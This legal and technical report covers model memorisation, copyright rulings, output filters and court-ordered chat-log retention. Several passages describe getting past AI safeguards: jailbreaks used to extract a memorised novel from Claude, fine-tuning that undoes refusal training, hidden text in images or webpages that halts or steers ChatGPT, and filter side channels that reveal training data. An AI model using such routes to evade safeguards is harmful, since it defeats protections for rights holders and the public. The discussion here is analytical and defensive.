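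The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is "fixed" and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A hard disk holding a model's weights is a material object, and a computer is a machine. But it is hard to say whether the weights count as a copy when the computer might produce the work on the first attempt, on the thousandth, or never. Lemley and Cooper find the statute and the case law largely unhelpful on this question.

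Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will take a functional approach and find a copy of a particular work in a model only if users can extract the work straightforwardly. On that test, Llama 3.1 70B very probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, since it generated nearly the whole book from the opening words. It probably doesn't contain a copy of a book that users can recover only in part, and only with 100,000 tries per passage. Between these extremes, the test gives developers little guidance on how much effort still counts as straightforward. Lemley and Cooper call this result unsatisfying as policy but think it is the most likely outcome under current law. Lemley has represented AI developers in some of the leading cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

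US judges have rejected the broader argument that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data. The appeals ruling against Ross Intelligence does not settle whether model weights count as a copy either. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (2026) reports that the ruling concerned the copying of protected material to build training data.

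None of the European cases has reached a final decision.

| Case | Are the weights a copy? | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v OpenAI*, Munich, November 2025 | Yes, of the memorised lyrics | Under appeal |
| *GEMA v Suno*, Munich, July 2026 | Yes, of the six compositions | Not final when Conventus Law wrote, with an appeal likely |
| *Getty v Stability AI*, London, November 2025 | No, because the model does not store the works | Appeal hearing due in November 2026 |
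| *Like Company v Google*, EU Court of Justice | Adviser recommends not answering the questions on training | Judgment still to come |

MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* cautions that a first-instance judgment under appeal has limited authority. The second Munich ruling adds less weight than one by different judges would have, because the same chamber wrote both and saw no need to ask the Court of Justice for guidance.

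### Objections to the Munich reasoning

Some critics deny that weights can be a copy at all. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that nobody can open a model file and read a song in it, because the file contains only a compressed statistical representation of patterns in the data. This argument is weak on its own, since nobody can read a song by opening an MP3 either, and an MP3 can still be a copy of the song.

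The objection is stronger if it is about reliability. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, describes memorisation as a "probabilistic, non-perceptible encoding". An MP3 player produces the same song from the file every time, whereas a model may need a particular prompt and many attempts. The Munich judges' comparison with compressed files is fair for a book that a model reproduces from its first line, but strained for a passage that appears once in a million tries. The judges set no minimum probability to separate the two cases. Lemley and Cooper's test at least offers a way to separate them, although it is vague.

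In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik criticises the OpenAI ruling on different grounds. He argues that the court treated the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as an infringement, which stretches the meaning of reproduction and undermines the text and data mining exception. Another post on IPKat, the intellectual property law blog that published his article, partly answers him. Discussing an Advocate General's opinion in a different case, it notes that incidental copies are still copies and suggests that the debate about memorisation may be inflated. The EU directive supports this reading, since it covers even indirect and temporary reproduction, so a developer may have reproduced a song without meaning to store it.

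That answers Wyczik's argument about reproduction but not the one about the exception. EU legislators created the exception so that companies could analyse works without negotiating a licence for each one. If memorising one song removes the exception's protection from a whole training run, and no developer can rule that out, the exception is nearly worthless to anyone training a large model. The Munich judges replied that authors receive no payment under the exception, that it presupposes analysis that doesn't affect their market, and that only the developer can control the risk of memorisation. These are good reasons to make a developer pay for the works its model has memorised, but they don't explain why it should lose the exception for millions of works the model didn't memorise.

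An appeal court could therefore keep the finding that heavily memorised works are copies while rejecting the broader statement about training. Developers would still face a legal problem whenever they store or publish a model that has memorised protected works.

### What changes when the developer releases the weights

If a German appeal court upholds the finding that model weights can contain copies of copyrighted works, any such copies in a hosted model would be limited in number and held on servers that the provider owns or rents. With an open-weight model, every download would make another copy, and the developer could not recall any of them.

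Release would also spread liability to people who had no part in the training. A company that downloads the model and runs it for German customers has a copy on its own servers and offers the public access to it, two of the acts the court held against Suno. Fine-tuning the model first does not reliably remove what it has memorised. But the judges attributed the offer and the outputs to Suno partly because it had trained the model, which this company has not done. No court has yet decided such a case.

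Websites that store model files for download have a better defence. EU law shields a service that stores its users' files as long as it doesn't know that they are illegal. Suno could not use this protection because the court regarded its outputs as its own content, but a website storing files that other people upload is closer to the kind of service legislators meant to protect. Once a rights holder notifies the website of an infringing model, it has to remove the file promptly or risk losing the protection. Most websites would probably remove the file rather than investigate whether the model had memorised the work.

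Publishing the weights may also weaken the developer's own defence. The making-available claim against Suno failed because users could not get the songs whenever they wanted. Anyone can download a published model at any time, with the memorised works inside. They then have full access to the weights, which the judges considered sufficient for a stable copy. Rights holders can also measure exactly what the model has memorised, which they cannot do with a hosted one. But a developer that only publishes a file does not run the service that produces the outputs, so it can argue more strongly that others are responsible for them.

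The table compares the two choices. The entries on release, and on hosting from outside Germany, are inferences from the rulings.

| Legal issue | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | On the provider's servers, so a German reproduction claim depends on servers in Germany | One more with each download, wherever the user is |
| Offering the model to the German public | Infringes if memorised works appear on open-ended prompts, probably even from servers abroad | Probably infringes too, since the public receives the copy itself |
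| Infringing outputs | The provider is liable | Probably whoever runs the model, but no court has decided |
| Importation into the UK | Probably none if the servers are abroad | A download can be an import, but lawful under the current ruling if the model contains no copy |
| Complying with an injunction | The provider can block, retrain or withdraw the model for everyone | The developer can remove the file, but existing copies remain |

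Moving the weights abroad therefore gives the provider of a hosted model only partial protection. If Suno had kept its model on servers in Ohio, GEMA would probably have lost the claim about copies stored in Germany. The claims about the offer and the outputs would have remained, because the service would still have been open to German users. Those two infringements could also have been enough for the Munich court to consider the training done in the United States. To escape German law more fully, Suno would have to stop serving Germany.

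An output filter can stop the chatbot from repeating a song, but on the Munich court's reasoning the song remains in the weights, and storing them in Germany infringes. The provider would have to move the weights out of Germany, license the song or remove it from the model. A good filter might still prevent a lawsuit, since GEMA proved memorisation from the outputs.

Hosting did not save Suno from liability, but it does make the injunction easier to obey, because Suno controls what it would have to change or withdraw. There may still be further litigation, because the judges left it to enforcement proceedings to decide whether the injunction covers versions of the model later than v3.5 and v4. A developer of an open-weight model would also have to worry about copies it could not reach, although a court might accept that it had done what it could.

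The functional test could give providers a stronger incentive to host models rather than release their weights. If US judges ask what an ordinary user can extract from the finished product, a provider could limit this with refusals and filters. The same weights might then count as containing no copy while they are behind an API, but as containing one after release, when users can switch those protections off. This difference disappears if judges look at the weights alone. Lemley and Cooper's short statement of the test, that it must be "straightforward to extract that work in outputs", fits either reading.

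UK copyright law currently gives a foreign developer little reason to choose hosting a model over releasing its weights, or the reverse. That could change if Getty wins its appeal, because a model would then be an infringing copy whenever training it in the UK would have infringed, regardless of what it had memorised. The rule would apply to weights brought into the UK, but a British user who sends prompts to a server in California imports nothing. A Getty victory could therefore discourage the release of weights in the UK more strongly than the Munich rulings do in Germany, while leaving services hosted abroad largely unaffected.

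Besides hosting their models, developers can license works, remove duplicates from the training data or release smaller models, which tend to memorise less. Under the Munich rulings, a model that has memorised no protected works is as legally safe to publish as it is to host. But this is hard to prove, because nobody has a list of every protected work to test against. A cautious developer might release its small models and keep its large ones on its servers. Outside researchers could then examine only the small models, which lack some of the abilities, and perhaps some of the dangers, of the large ones.

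### The effect on oversight

The control over a hosted model that lets a provider obey a copyright injunction also helps when the model turns out to be dangerous. If testers discover that the model gives workable instructions for making a nerve agent, the provider can block such requests the same day and search its logs for people who made them. The developer of an open-weight model cannot stop anyone from using the old version. If copyright law leads a developer to host such a model rather than release its weights, the public gains some protection.

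This protection depends on the provider using its control over the model. Copyright law gives the provider a reason to look for song lyrics, but not for instructions for making nerve agents. A provider that hosts a model only to limit its legal exposure may keep few logs and employ few reviewers, and outsiders would have trouble finding this out. If the model were open-weight, outsiders could at least test the weights themselves.

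Independent researchers lose the most from a move to hosting, because few providers let them inspect or alter a model's internals. If a court orders a provider to withdraw a model over six songs, researchers can no longer repeat earlier safety experiments on it, even though those experiments had nothing to do with the songs. University researchers could also lose access to downloaded weights. It is unclear whether the EU's mining exception for research organisations covers keeping a model that contains infringing copies, and a university's lawyers may prefer to avoid the risk.

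Organisations that run models locally, such as hospitals that keep patient records in-house, would come to depend on outside providers. The European Copyright Society has warned about such dependence, and its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* adds that renting AI from foreign multinationals would not solve the problems of creators' consent and share of the revenue. The Suno ruling gives some support to this second point, because it entitles GEMA to damages for four songs, and the multinationals are the companies best able to pay for licences and continue operating.

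## Filters that block copied text and personal data in outputs

A provider that hosts its model can filter each reply before the user sees it. The Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics memorised in the weights are a copy, which filtering replies does not remove. American judges have counted filters much more in providers' favour, because fair use depends partly on how much protected text reaches the public.

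### Two California rulings

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California ruled within two days of each other that training AI on books was fair use in the case before them. Both noted that users could not get the plaintiffs' books out of the product.

The earlier ruling came in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Three authors had sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on their books, and they argued that training had compressed almost verbatim copies into the weights. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup took this for granted and still found the training fair. The memorised text had gone no further than the model, because Anthropic had put software between the model and the public that filtered both prompts and replies. The authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy.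 Alsup wrote that they "would have a different case" if it had. (He refused to excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, over which the company later settled.)

Alsup compared Anthropic's filtering software to the limits in Google Books, which lets people search scanned books but shows them only snippets. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because Google's limits were fixed. Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten, so no series of searches could bring up a complete book. An output filter checks each reply separately, and a determined user can look for wording that gets past it. Later that summer, Ahmed and colleagues bypassed the safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and extracted nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel. Their result doesn't show that the three authors' books could also have been extracted, but nobody had tested the filter in court,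 because the authors had not disputed that it worked.

Ropes & Gray's *From Books to Bots* (2025) advises developers to install robust output filtering and monitoring, because the absence of infringing outputs was central to Alsup's finding. The US Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, also mentions the filtering software.

*Kadrey v. Meta* concerned Meta's Llama models, which are open-weight, so the developer cannot put a filter between them and their users. Meta instead used what it calls "mitigations", training the models after the main training run not to output certain text, including copyrighted material. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract training data and got no more than 50 tokens from any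 of the thirteen plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert used the Llama model most prone to repeating its training data and got 50 tokens in 60% of her tests. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books in any meaningful way.

That conclusion was sound for these plaintiffs, but J. K. Rowling could have brought very different evidence, because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of the first *Harry Potter* novel and very little of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The mitigations are also easier to undo than a filter on a server, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model, as Liu and colleagues did to recover memorised text.

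### From a helpful fact to a duty

A court-approved agreement in *Concord v. Anthropic* requires Anthropic to keep its output filters. Several music publishers sued the company in 2023 over song lyrics and asked for an early court order requiring it to maintain effective guardrails. The two sides reached an agreement on that part of the request, and the judge approved it in January 2025. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails and apply similar ones to new models and products. It may change how they work if the changes do not materially weaken them. If the publishers report that Claude is still producing lyrics, Anthropic must investigate and reply, and the publishers can take an unresolved dispute to the judge.

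Under the Concord agreement, Anthropic must answer to a court if it drops its lyrics filter from a new model to save money or reduce refusals. This goes further than *Bartz*, where the filter was only a fact in the company's favour. Few published documents make a company answerable to a court for keeping a safety classifier running. Anthropic admitted no infringement, and the agreement did not resolve the dispute over training.

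The US Copyright Office took a similar view in its report on generative AI training, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025. Copying entire works normally counts against a defendant under the third fair use factor, the amount taken. The Office suggested that this should weigh less heavily if the developer effectively limits the model's ability to output protected material from its training data. Courts don't have to follow the Office, but its reasoning shows why a filter matters even in a lawsuit about training, since a judge may consider how much text the public can get as well as how much the developer copied.

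Szpunar's test in *Like Company v Google* would give European providers a different reason to filter, because one factor is whether the provider took credible and effective measures against infringing answers. The Court of Justice used much the same words about YouTube in 2021, when it asked whether a platform had done what a reasonably diligent operator would do about illegal uploads. A provider following Szpunar's test would need more than a clause in its terms of use to show that its filter works, such as results on a test set of protected articles. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for its signatories to have safeguards against infringing outputs.

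Szpunar's test is easier to meet for the answers at issue in that case than for memorised books. When Gemini summarises a news article that it has just fetched, the provider can compare the draft directly with that article instead of searching a library of every protected work. The provider still has to decide how much overlap to allow. The EU right that Like Company relies on does not cover individual words or "very short extracts", but the directive sets no word limit for such extracts.

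### Contracts that make customers keep the filter on

Most businesses that use AI models buy access from a provider and worry that a copyright owner will sue them over an output. Since 2023, the large providers have offered an indemnity, a promise to defend the customer in such a case and pay the damages. The promise usually has conditions about filters.

GitHub's terms for Copilot, its programming assistant, offered this protection only to customers who had set its filter to block matches with public code. Microsoft published a list of measures for customers who built their own applications on OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud. Under these measures, applications that generated text had to run Microsoft's detector for protected text in blocking mode. Google's terms excluded customers who disabled or circumvented its filters and source citations, and OpenAI's terms excluded those who disabled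 or ignored its citation, filtering or safety features.

These clauses have probably influenced more deployments than any ruling so far, because they reach customers who will never read a ruling. A software company that switches the filter off gains a few more completed replies but takes on the risk of statutory damages, so its lawyers will normally tell it to leave the filter on. A company that runs a downloaded open-weight model usually has nobody to indemnify it and decides for itself whether to use a filter.

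Two of the conditions also reach beyond copyright. Microsoft required a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safeguards, and OpenAI's wording included safety features in general. Under these contracts, a customer who turns off a safety check can lose protection against a copyright claim.

### A company that never showed the copied text and lost

Filters help a developer defend against claims about a model's outputs. They may be useless if the judge objects to what the developer built with the copied text, as a judge did in the case against Ross Intelligence.

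Ross sold a legal search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy. Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the drafters rated from great to irrelevant. For many of the questions, the drafters used headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. The trial judge found that 2,243 headnotes had been copied so closely that no reasonable juror could disagree, although the software never showed headnotes to users.

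Ross argued in the district court that copying is a permissible intermediate step if the copied material stays out of the product, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Breaking Court Rules That Developers Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI* reports that in February 2025 the judge did decide the third fair use factor for Ross, because the headnotes did not appear in the outputs. But he rejected the fair use defense overall, mainly because Ross had set out to compete with Westlaw.

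The appeals court agreed on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Circuit Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the use was not fair, because Ross wanted to compete directly and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Its advertisements compared the two products, and some law firms had switched. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the judge's view that training an AI program made the use "minimally transformative at best". Ross had already gone out of business, closing its platform in 2021 and blaming the cost of the lawsuit, Claims Journal reports.

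No output filter could have changed the outcome for Ross, because its outputs contained nothing that a filter would block. Developers of general chatbots can argue that their case is different because Ross's software wrote no new text, and Alsup had already distinguished the trial ruling on that ground in *Bartz*. But even with a perfect filter, a company that trains a model on recipes to sell a recipe service, or on medical reference articles to sell a medical reference service, looks more like Ross than like Anthropic.

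Chhabria raised a broader version of the problem in *Kadrey*. He thought AI models could flood the market with books similar to those they were trained on, and that this harm would often defeat fair use if plaintiffs proved it. The thirteen plaintiffs had hardly argued the point and had no evidence for it. A filter doesn't help against this claim either, because the competing books need not contain any copied sentences. Alsup rejected the theory, comparing such competition to competition from schoolchildren who have learned to write well. How much legal protection a filter gives in the US depends a good deal on which judge the appeals courts follow.

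### How a filter finds copied text

The simplest output filter compares the model's draft with an index of protected text. The numbers in this example are assumptions chosen to show how the settings interact.

Suppose a provider wants to protect 100,000 books of 100,000 words each. Its software removes capitals and punctuation and cuts each book into overlapping windows of 12 words, so that words 1 to 12 form one window and words 2 to 13 form the next. This makes about 10 billion windows. The software converts each window into a number called a hash and records the hashes in a compact table. One common design, a Bloom filter, needs about 12 gigabytes, which fits in a server's memory. At that size, it wrongly reports a match for about 1% of windows that are not in the table.

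Building the index raises a copyright question because it requires copying the books. Alsup noted in *Bartz* that neither side had challenged any copies Anthropic might have used for its filtering software, and he left the question undecided. The index will also lack any work that the provider does not have or did not think to include.

When the model drafts a 300-word reply, the software cuts it into 289 windows in the same way and looks each one up. Because the table is wrong 1% of the time, about three windows will match by accident even if the reply is original. A single match is therefore weak evidence of copying, so the provider needs a threshold higher than one match.

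The provider could block any reply with a run of at least 50 copied words, which produces at least 39 matching windows in a row. Accidental matches will practically never run that long. But a copy with every twentieth word changed would pass, because its longest run is 19 words, even though 95% of the words are the same. A second rule could block replies in which more than 30% of the windows match. This would catch the altered copy, where about 40% match because 8 of every 20 windows fall between the changed words. The percentage rule would miss a 600-word reply containing one copied paragraph of 60 words, since only about 8% of its windows match. The rule about runs would catch that reply, so it makes sense to use both.

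The window's length also matters. Five-word windows would match everyday phrases such as "at the end of the day" in thousands of books. With 50-word windows, coincidental matches would almost never happen, but changing one word in every 50 would be enough to avoid a match.

The last setting determines what the software does after it finds a match. It can withhold the reply, cut it off, ask the model for a summary instead, or show the text with its source. GitHub Copilot's filter compares a suggestion and the code around it with public code on GitHub, in stretches of about 150 characters. Customers can choose to hide matches or see them with links to the original code and its licence. Chat services face an extra difficulty because they display words as the model generates them. If a filter blocks a reply at the fiftieth copied word, the user will already have seen the first 49 unless the provider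 delays the display.

### What the error rates mean in practice

Even a filter with low error rates can block more lawful replies than infringing ones if infringement is rare. For example, a service might send 10 million replies, of which 1,000 infringe copyright. A filter that catches 95% of the infringing replies and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the lawful ones would block 950 infringing replies and about 10,000 lawful ones.

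| | Blocked | Shown to the user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infringing replies | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Lawful replies | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |

Because lawful replies outnumber infringing ones by about 10,000 to 1, the filter makes about 10,000 wrong blocks and only 950 correct ones. Fewer than one in eleven blocked replies infringes. To make as many correct blocks as wrong ones, the provider would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one in 10,500 lawful replies.

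A cheaper improvement is to check the blocked replies again. Suppose a slower program compares each of the 10,949 blocked replies with the work it seems to copy, and releases 99% of the lawful replies and 2% of the infringing ones. That would leave 931 correct blocks and about 100 wrong ones, but 19 more infringing replies would get through. The slower program runs on only about one reply in a thousand, so it adds little to the cost.

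The result also depends on what people ask for. If the same filter ran on a service where one reply in a hundred infringed, it would block 95,000 replies correctly and 9,900 wrongly. A provider can therefore reserve its strictest settings for prompts that ask for the text of a book or song.

None of these percentages was measured. Providers rarely publish the error rates of their copyright filters, and the true rates are hard to determine because a match doesn't establish whether a reply infringes copyright. For example, a student who asks for four lines of a recent poem to discuss in an essay may be quoting them lawfully, but the filter detects the same match whether or not the use is lawful.

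The 95% figure also applies to ordinary traffic, not to people trying to evade the filter. An exact filter will catch the same copied passage every time, but they can often get past it by changing the passage slightly.

### Four ways to stop a copied reply

Exact matching is only one of the methods available, and providers can combine it with others.

| Method | How it works | What gets past it | What it wrongly blocks | If the developer releases the weights |
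|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Looks for identical runs of words in an index | Changed words, odd spacing, translations | Lawful quotations, licensed text | Stays on the provider's server |
| Fuzzy matching | Lines up the reply with indexed works and tolerates small differences | Loose paraphrases, works missing from the index | The same, plus parodies and stock phrases | Stays on the provider's server |
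| Trained classifier | Scores a prompt or reply after learning from examples | Unfamiliar works, disguised requests | Original writing that resembles a protected work | Stays behind unless published separately |
| Refusal training | Teaches the model itself to decline | Jailbreaks, fine-tuning | Harmless questions about a song or book | Goes with the weights, but users can undo it |

Filters that block only exact matches are known to miss near-copies. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2023), by Ippolito and colleagues, describes a filter that stopped a model from ever producing a verbatim run of its training text. The model still leaked memorised text in slightly altered form, sometimes when the researchers asked for a change of style, such as all capitals, and sometimes with the original prompt alone. When the filter blocked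 the exact next word, the model produced a different one and continued with a near-copy.

Fuzzy matching would catch many of these near-copies, but it takes more computing, and someone must decide how similar is too similar. A trained classifier can detect a request for a song's full lyrics before the model generates a reply, which saves computing. But its score comes without an explanation, so a rights holder who asks why a particular song got through will not get a clear answer. If the filter uses an index instead, an engineer can add the missing song the same afternoon.

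Of the four methods, only refusal training comes with an open-weight model. How well it works depends on how persistently the user asks, as Ahmed and colleagues showed in tests of GPT-4.1.

It probably makes sense for a hosted service to run a trained classifier on prompts and an exact-match filter on replies, and to use fuzzy matching only on the cases those two flag. Developers of open-weight models have to rely on refusal training or prevent memorisation, for example by removing duplicates from the training data.

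### Blocking a person's name

Privacy complaints led OpenAI to adopt a much cruder filter. In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would begin a reply, stop when it reached the name and show an error message. Users then found several more names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

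Some of these people had an obvious reason to complain. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue for defamation in 2023 because ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. Turley, an American law professor, had written about ChatGPT accusing him of sexual harassment on the basis of a newspaper article that did not exist. Scorza was a member of Italy's data protection authority. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it unblocked that name. It did not explain the other blocks in detail. Some were probably linked to particular legal complaints, but this is unproven.

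A name filter compares the model's reply with a short list of names and stops the reply when it finds a match, so it needs no index of books and hardly any computing. It is very good at keeping false stories from appearing next to a listed name, but it has serious faults as a way of protecting personal data.

Many people are called David Mayer, and a filter that matches only the name blocks replies about all of them. A teacher with a David Mayer in the class could not have used ChatGPT to sort a list of pupils. The filter also blocks true statements along with false ones, so a historian could not get an accurate account of Hood's part in the bribery scandal. But a user who asked about "the mayor who was involved in the banknote bribery case" might still have received the false version if the reply left out Hood's name.

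The same difficulty came up in April 2024, when the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a GDPR complaint that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI answered that it could block replies about this person but could not block the date alone. A complete block is a poor remedy for someone well known, because the public has a legitimate interest in the rest of the information.

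Name blocks also gave third parties a new way to disrupt ChatGPT. The engineer Riley Goodside showed that a blocked name in faint lettering inside an image could make ChatGPT stop mid-reply. A website owner could likewise put a blocked name in a page's text to stop ChatGPT from summarising it.

Filters that look for patterns are more useful for personal data such as email addresses, phone numbers and payment card numbers, because they can recognise the format without a list of the people concerned. Card numbers also include a check digit, and nine out of ten random numbers fail the check, which removes most false alarms. But a pattern filter can't tell a private phone number from a company's helpline, and it can't detect a false accusation, which has no fixed format.

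### What copyright filters do for safety

The most plausible benefit is that safety filters can reuse software built for copyright filters. A provider that checks for copied text already has software to hold back a draft, score it, apply a threshold, replace the reply and record the result. Adding a safety classifier at the same point costs much less than starting from nothing. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, runs detectors for protected text, violence, self-harm and jailbreaks in one filtering system. If a provider would not otherwise have built such a system, a copyright ruling could leave it better equipped to stop dangerous replies.

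The detectors are hardly interchangeable. An index recognises only particular wording, so it would miss instructions for making a nerve agent that were worded differently but just as dangerous. Only the trained classifiers have much in common, and each needs its own examples and tests.

Copyright filters and safety classifiers both add refusals, and users will tolerate only so many. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a set of classifiers against weapons-related requests raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by about 24%. On 10 million replies, that is 38,000 more refusals, and the copyright filter in the worked example would add another 10,000. If customers complain, the provider may want to loosen one of the two. A company with an agreement like Anthropic's in the Concord case has a legal reason to leave its copyright filter alone, so the safety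 classifier would be easier to loosen. There is no public evidence that any provider has done this.

In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled on Poland's challenge to the EU rules that lead platforms to filter user uploads. It upheld the rules on the understanding that lawful uploads stay available, and said that a filter which does not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression. It is uncertain whether the Court would apply the same standard to a chatbot, since the chatbot's provider generates the text itself. If it did, a provider in the position Szpunar describes would have to show that its filter blocks enough without blocking too much.

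Filters can also mislead outside testers, who may take a refusal as evidence that a novel isn't in the weights. Alsup's ruling lowers the legal risk of leaving a memorised novel there, because he assumed that Claude's models had memorised the books and gave Anthropic credit for keeping the text from users. An American provider therefore has a strong reason to stop visible copying but less reason to reduce memorisation.

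A filter that blocks any output matching the training data can reveal that data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti et al., 2023) shows that an attacker can check whether a text was in the training set by getting the model to repeat it and seeing whether the filter blocks the output. By testing guesses piece by piece, the researchers could recover secret cryptographic keys from the training data, including keys that the model had never memorised. A provider can reduce this risk by having the filter check outputs only against published works, which contain no secrets, and by handling private data separately.

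There is no evidence on whether a copyright filter has ever made an AI model safer. Judges Alsup and Chhabria considered filters and mitigations only as evidence about copying. Ippolito, Debenedetti and their colleagues measured leaks of training data. None of them compared how much dangerous help a service gave before and after it installed a copyright filter. A provider could make this comparison if it kept its logs and recorded when each filter came into use.

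## Court orders to keep and hand over conversation logs

A provider's logs are the best record of how often its filters fail, so copyright owners want them as evidence. In the largest dispute of this kind, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted, and later ordered it to hand over 20 million other chats.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in late 2023, as ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) recounts. Other news organisations and book authors brought similar cases, and the same Manhattan court handles them together. Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rules first on disputes over discovery, the stage before trial when each side must give the other relevant evidence. The newspapers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often users had received their articles. A reply that repeats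 an article may itself infringe copyright, and replies that save people a visit to a newspaper's site are relevant to market harm, one of the factors in deciding fair use.

### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025 the newspapers complained that OpenAI was deleting logs they might need. Wang refused to make the company keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still had not told her whether it would keep any of these chats without a court order. *Order* (Wang, 2025), dated 13 May, therefore directed OpenAI to set aside and keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

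According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the preservation order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, along with ordinary API customers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and replies OpenAI never stored. Plus users could therefore no longer permanently delete a chat, although Enterprise customers still could.

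OpenAI objected the next day in a letter dated 14 May 2025, arguing that the order forced it to disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing. Wang replied in her second *Order* (2025), dated 16 May, that this assumed deleted chats were like the ones OpenAI kept. She had earlier imagined a user who gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

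The judges worried that the kept chats would be a biased sample. Suppose users delete 10% of their chats, and a copied article appears in 1 of every 10,000 kept chats but in 1 of every 1,000 deleted ones. The rate across all chats is then 1.9 in 10,000, so a sample of kept chats would underestimate the rate by about half. Nobody had shown that deleted chats differ in this way, and people also delete chats about illnesses and debts. But OpenAI could have tested the assumption without keeping every chat. In this example, a random sample of one million deleted chats would contain about 1,000 copied articles, give or take 60, which is precise enough to detect the difference.

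Wang invited the parties to propose a test of this kind, or limits on what OpenAI had to keep. She left the full order in place in the meantime, though she acknowledged that its proportionality was still an open question. Her caution is understandable, since a court cannot restore deleted data. At a hearing on 27 May, she told OpenAI that the order was "not forever" and that the logs would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

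OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October the company said it still held a limited set of chats from April to September, which the Times continued to demand. Only a small legal and security team could open these chats, and only to meet legal obligations. Reviewers looking for misuse could not search them, so the extra months of logs did not help safety monitoring.

### The conflict with European deletion duties

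Many of the people whose deleted chats OpenAI had to keep under Wang's May orders lived in Europe, though neither order mentions the GDPR by name. The GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data it needs for legal claims, which gave OpenAI a much stronger argument for keeping a chat about a Times article than one about a user's health. The GDPR also exempts data that a company has a legal duty to keep, but only if the duty comes from EU or member state law, so an American order does not qualify.

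Under Article 48, a separate GDPR rule, a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable in Europe only under an international agreement, although a company may still have another lawful ground for the transfer. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that American courts can order disclosure even when a foreign law forbids it. A provider with users on both continents that receives an order from a New York court can therefore risk a European fine if it complies and court sanctions if it doesn't.

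On its web page, OpenAI addressed whether the order violated the GDPR without answering yes or no. It said that it was complying "because we must follow the law" and that the demand did not match its privacy standards. The duty ended in September, after four and a half months, and OpenAI no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. This removed most of the conflict.

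### Why the court wanted all 20 million chats

The newspapers also wanted to examine chats that OpenAI had kept in the normal way. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), they first demanded 1.4 billion chats. In July 2025 they asked Wang to order a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. The newspapers accepted the smaller sample but reserved the right to ask for more.

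OpenAI had defended its approach to sampling with a California judge's use of Cochran's formula, a standard way to choose a sample size:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here p is the expected rate of the event, e is the acceptable error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A sample of 9,604 chats is enough to measure the rate of an event that occurs in about half of chats to within one percentage point. Rare events require far larger samples. If one chat in 100,000 contains a copied article and the experts accept an error of 14% of that rate in either direction, the required sample size, n, is about 20 million chats. That sample would contain about 200 copied articles, give or take 28.

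The newspapers also wanted to see how copying had changed over the 23 months, The Decoder reported. In this example, 200 copied articles spread over 23 months is about 9 a month, too few to distinguish a modest change from chance. A sample of 120 million would have given about 52 a month. The newspapers had a sound statistical reason to ask for a larger sample, unless the true rate of copying was much higher.

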